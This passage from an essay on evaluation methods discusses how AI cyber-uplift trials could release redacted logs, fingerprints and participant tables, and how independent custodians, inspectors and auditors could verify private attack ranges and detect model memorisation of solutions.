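Researchers can also release records of what happened on a range without releasing the range itself. The GAMBiT project, which studied how cognitive biases affect human attackers, did this. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 19 or 20 skilled attackers each. Every participant spent two eight-hour days in a separate copy of a company network with about 40 machines. The researchers planted misleading clues in the first and third experiments but not in the second.

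The data come to about 5.6 terabytes. Each participant's records include questionnaires, psychological test scores, personal notes, keystrokes, commands and alerts from the network's intrusion detection system. The release also includes network maps, lists of the services on each machine and fingerprints for detecting corrupted files. Recordings of network traffic are public only for the first experiment, and researchers have to request the others. Beltz and colleagues don't list the working network among the released items.

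With this material, other researchers can recalculate the results, count progress differently or look for errors in the scoring. They could probably build a rough copy of the network from the maps, but they can't test new attackers on the original.

An uplift trial that released the same material about an active range would publish the range's solution, so the team would have to redact the logs. The method of redaction would determine whether outsiders could look for recall. If the team blacked out every password, readers couldn't tell one from another. If it gave each password its own label and used that label throughout, readers could see that "Password 7" appeared in the model's answer at 10:14, before the participant first found it in a file at 11:02. They could identify this non-causal step without learning the password. The team should also mark which passwords an attacker could plausibly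 guess.

Outsiders can't tell from redacted logs whether the team redacted them honestly, so the team should publish fingerprints of the originals. An auditor can then compare a random sample of the redacted logs with the originals.

The data could also identify people. In a trial with 100 participants, colleagues might recognize someone from their age, job and hacking qualifications. Keystroke records can also contain personal passwords. A team could publish a table with each person's arm, skill group, furthest step and times, and share the rest only with researchers who sign an access agreement. The table would be enough to recalculate the uplift and test whether a few unusual participants produced it.

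### A schedule for one trial

Suppose a university team plans a trial with 120 novices and has built two private ranges to the same specification, each with five machines and nine steps. Its schedule might look like this:

- **11 January 2027:** The team registers the study. The entry includes the specification, the main outcome, the model versions, the funders, everyone who has seen the ranges and a release date of 1 June 2028.
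- **1 February:** The team publishes salted fingerprints of both ranges, their solutions and their scoring rules, and gives encrypted copies to two custodians. A public random number then decides which range the participants will attack.
- **15 February:** An outside inspector, who has signed a confidentiality agreement, traces the origin of the scripts and attacks the chosen range. She finds a shortcut past the fourth step. The team closes it, has her test the route again, and publishes a new fingerprint with an explanation.
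- **1 March to 23 April:** The participants attack the range. Each evening the team publishes fingerprints of that day's session records, before anyone has analysed them.
- **3 May:** A public random number selects 12 of the 120 records, and an auditor compares them with the team's scoring.
- **12 July:** The team publishes its paper, the inspector's and auditor's reports, the participant table, redacted logs and the sister range.
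- **September:** One custodian runs the trial's models alone on the private range, under a no-retention agreement, and publishes the results.
- **1 June 2028:** The custodians release the private range, its solution and the salt. Anyone can now check the fingerprints and attack the network.

A government deciding in August 2027 would have everything except the range and the custodian's results. It would still rely on the inspector's word that the range was new, but it would know her name and what she had examined.

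The sister range and the custodian's model runs are the most expensive parts. A small team might reasonably drop them to save money if it committed to an early release. The fingerprints cost almost nothing, and the inspection should cost little compared with the trial.

### Whether custodians concentrate trust

With custodians, readers could end up trusting a few organizations instead of many research teams. Few organizations can build and attack a company-sized network, and some of them already work for AI developers or governments. If one organization held the ranges for most uplift trials, a single theft could expose all of those ranges, and a mistake in its methods could affect every study it approved. It could also damage a team's credibility just by declining to take the team's range.

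Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on private tests through its SEAL leaderboards. Truong and colleagues warn that these tests may share patterns with the data Scale AI has sold, which would favour its customers' models even if nobody intended to cheat.

A team can limit a custodian's power by dividing the work. Cruz and Aji recommend that separate groups set the rules, prepare the tasks, run the models and write the report. In an uplift trial, one organization could store the range, another could inspect it and a third could audit the scoring. With the fingerprint public, no custodian could alter the range unnoticed. Once the range was published, anyone could check the inspector's report, so an inspector who had missed a copied attack path would risk embarrassment.

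Dividing the work requires more qualified organizations, which are already scarce, and a later release can't show whether a custodian secretly passed the range to a developer. But without a custodian or an inspector, readers have to rely on one team until the release, and that team built the range, ran the trial and has the most to lose if somebody finds a fault.
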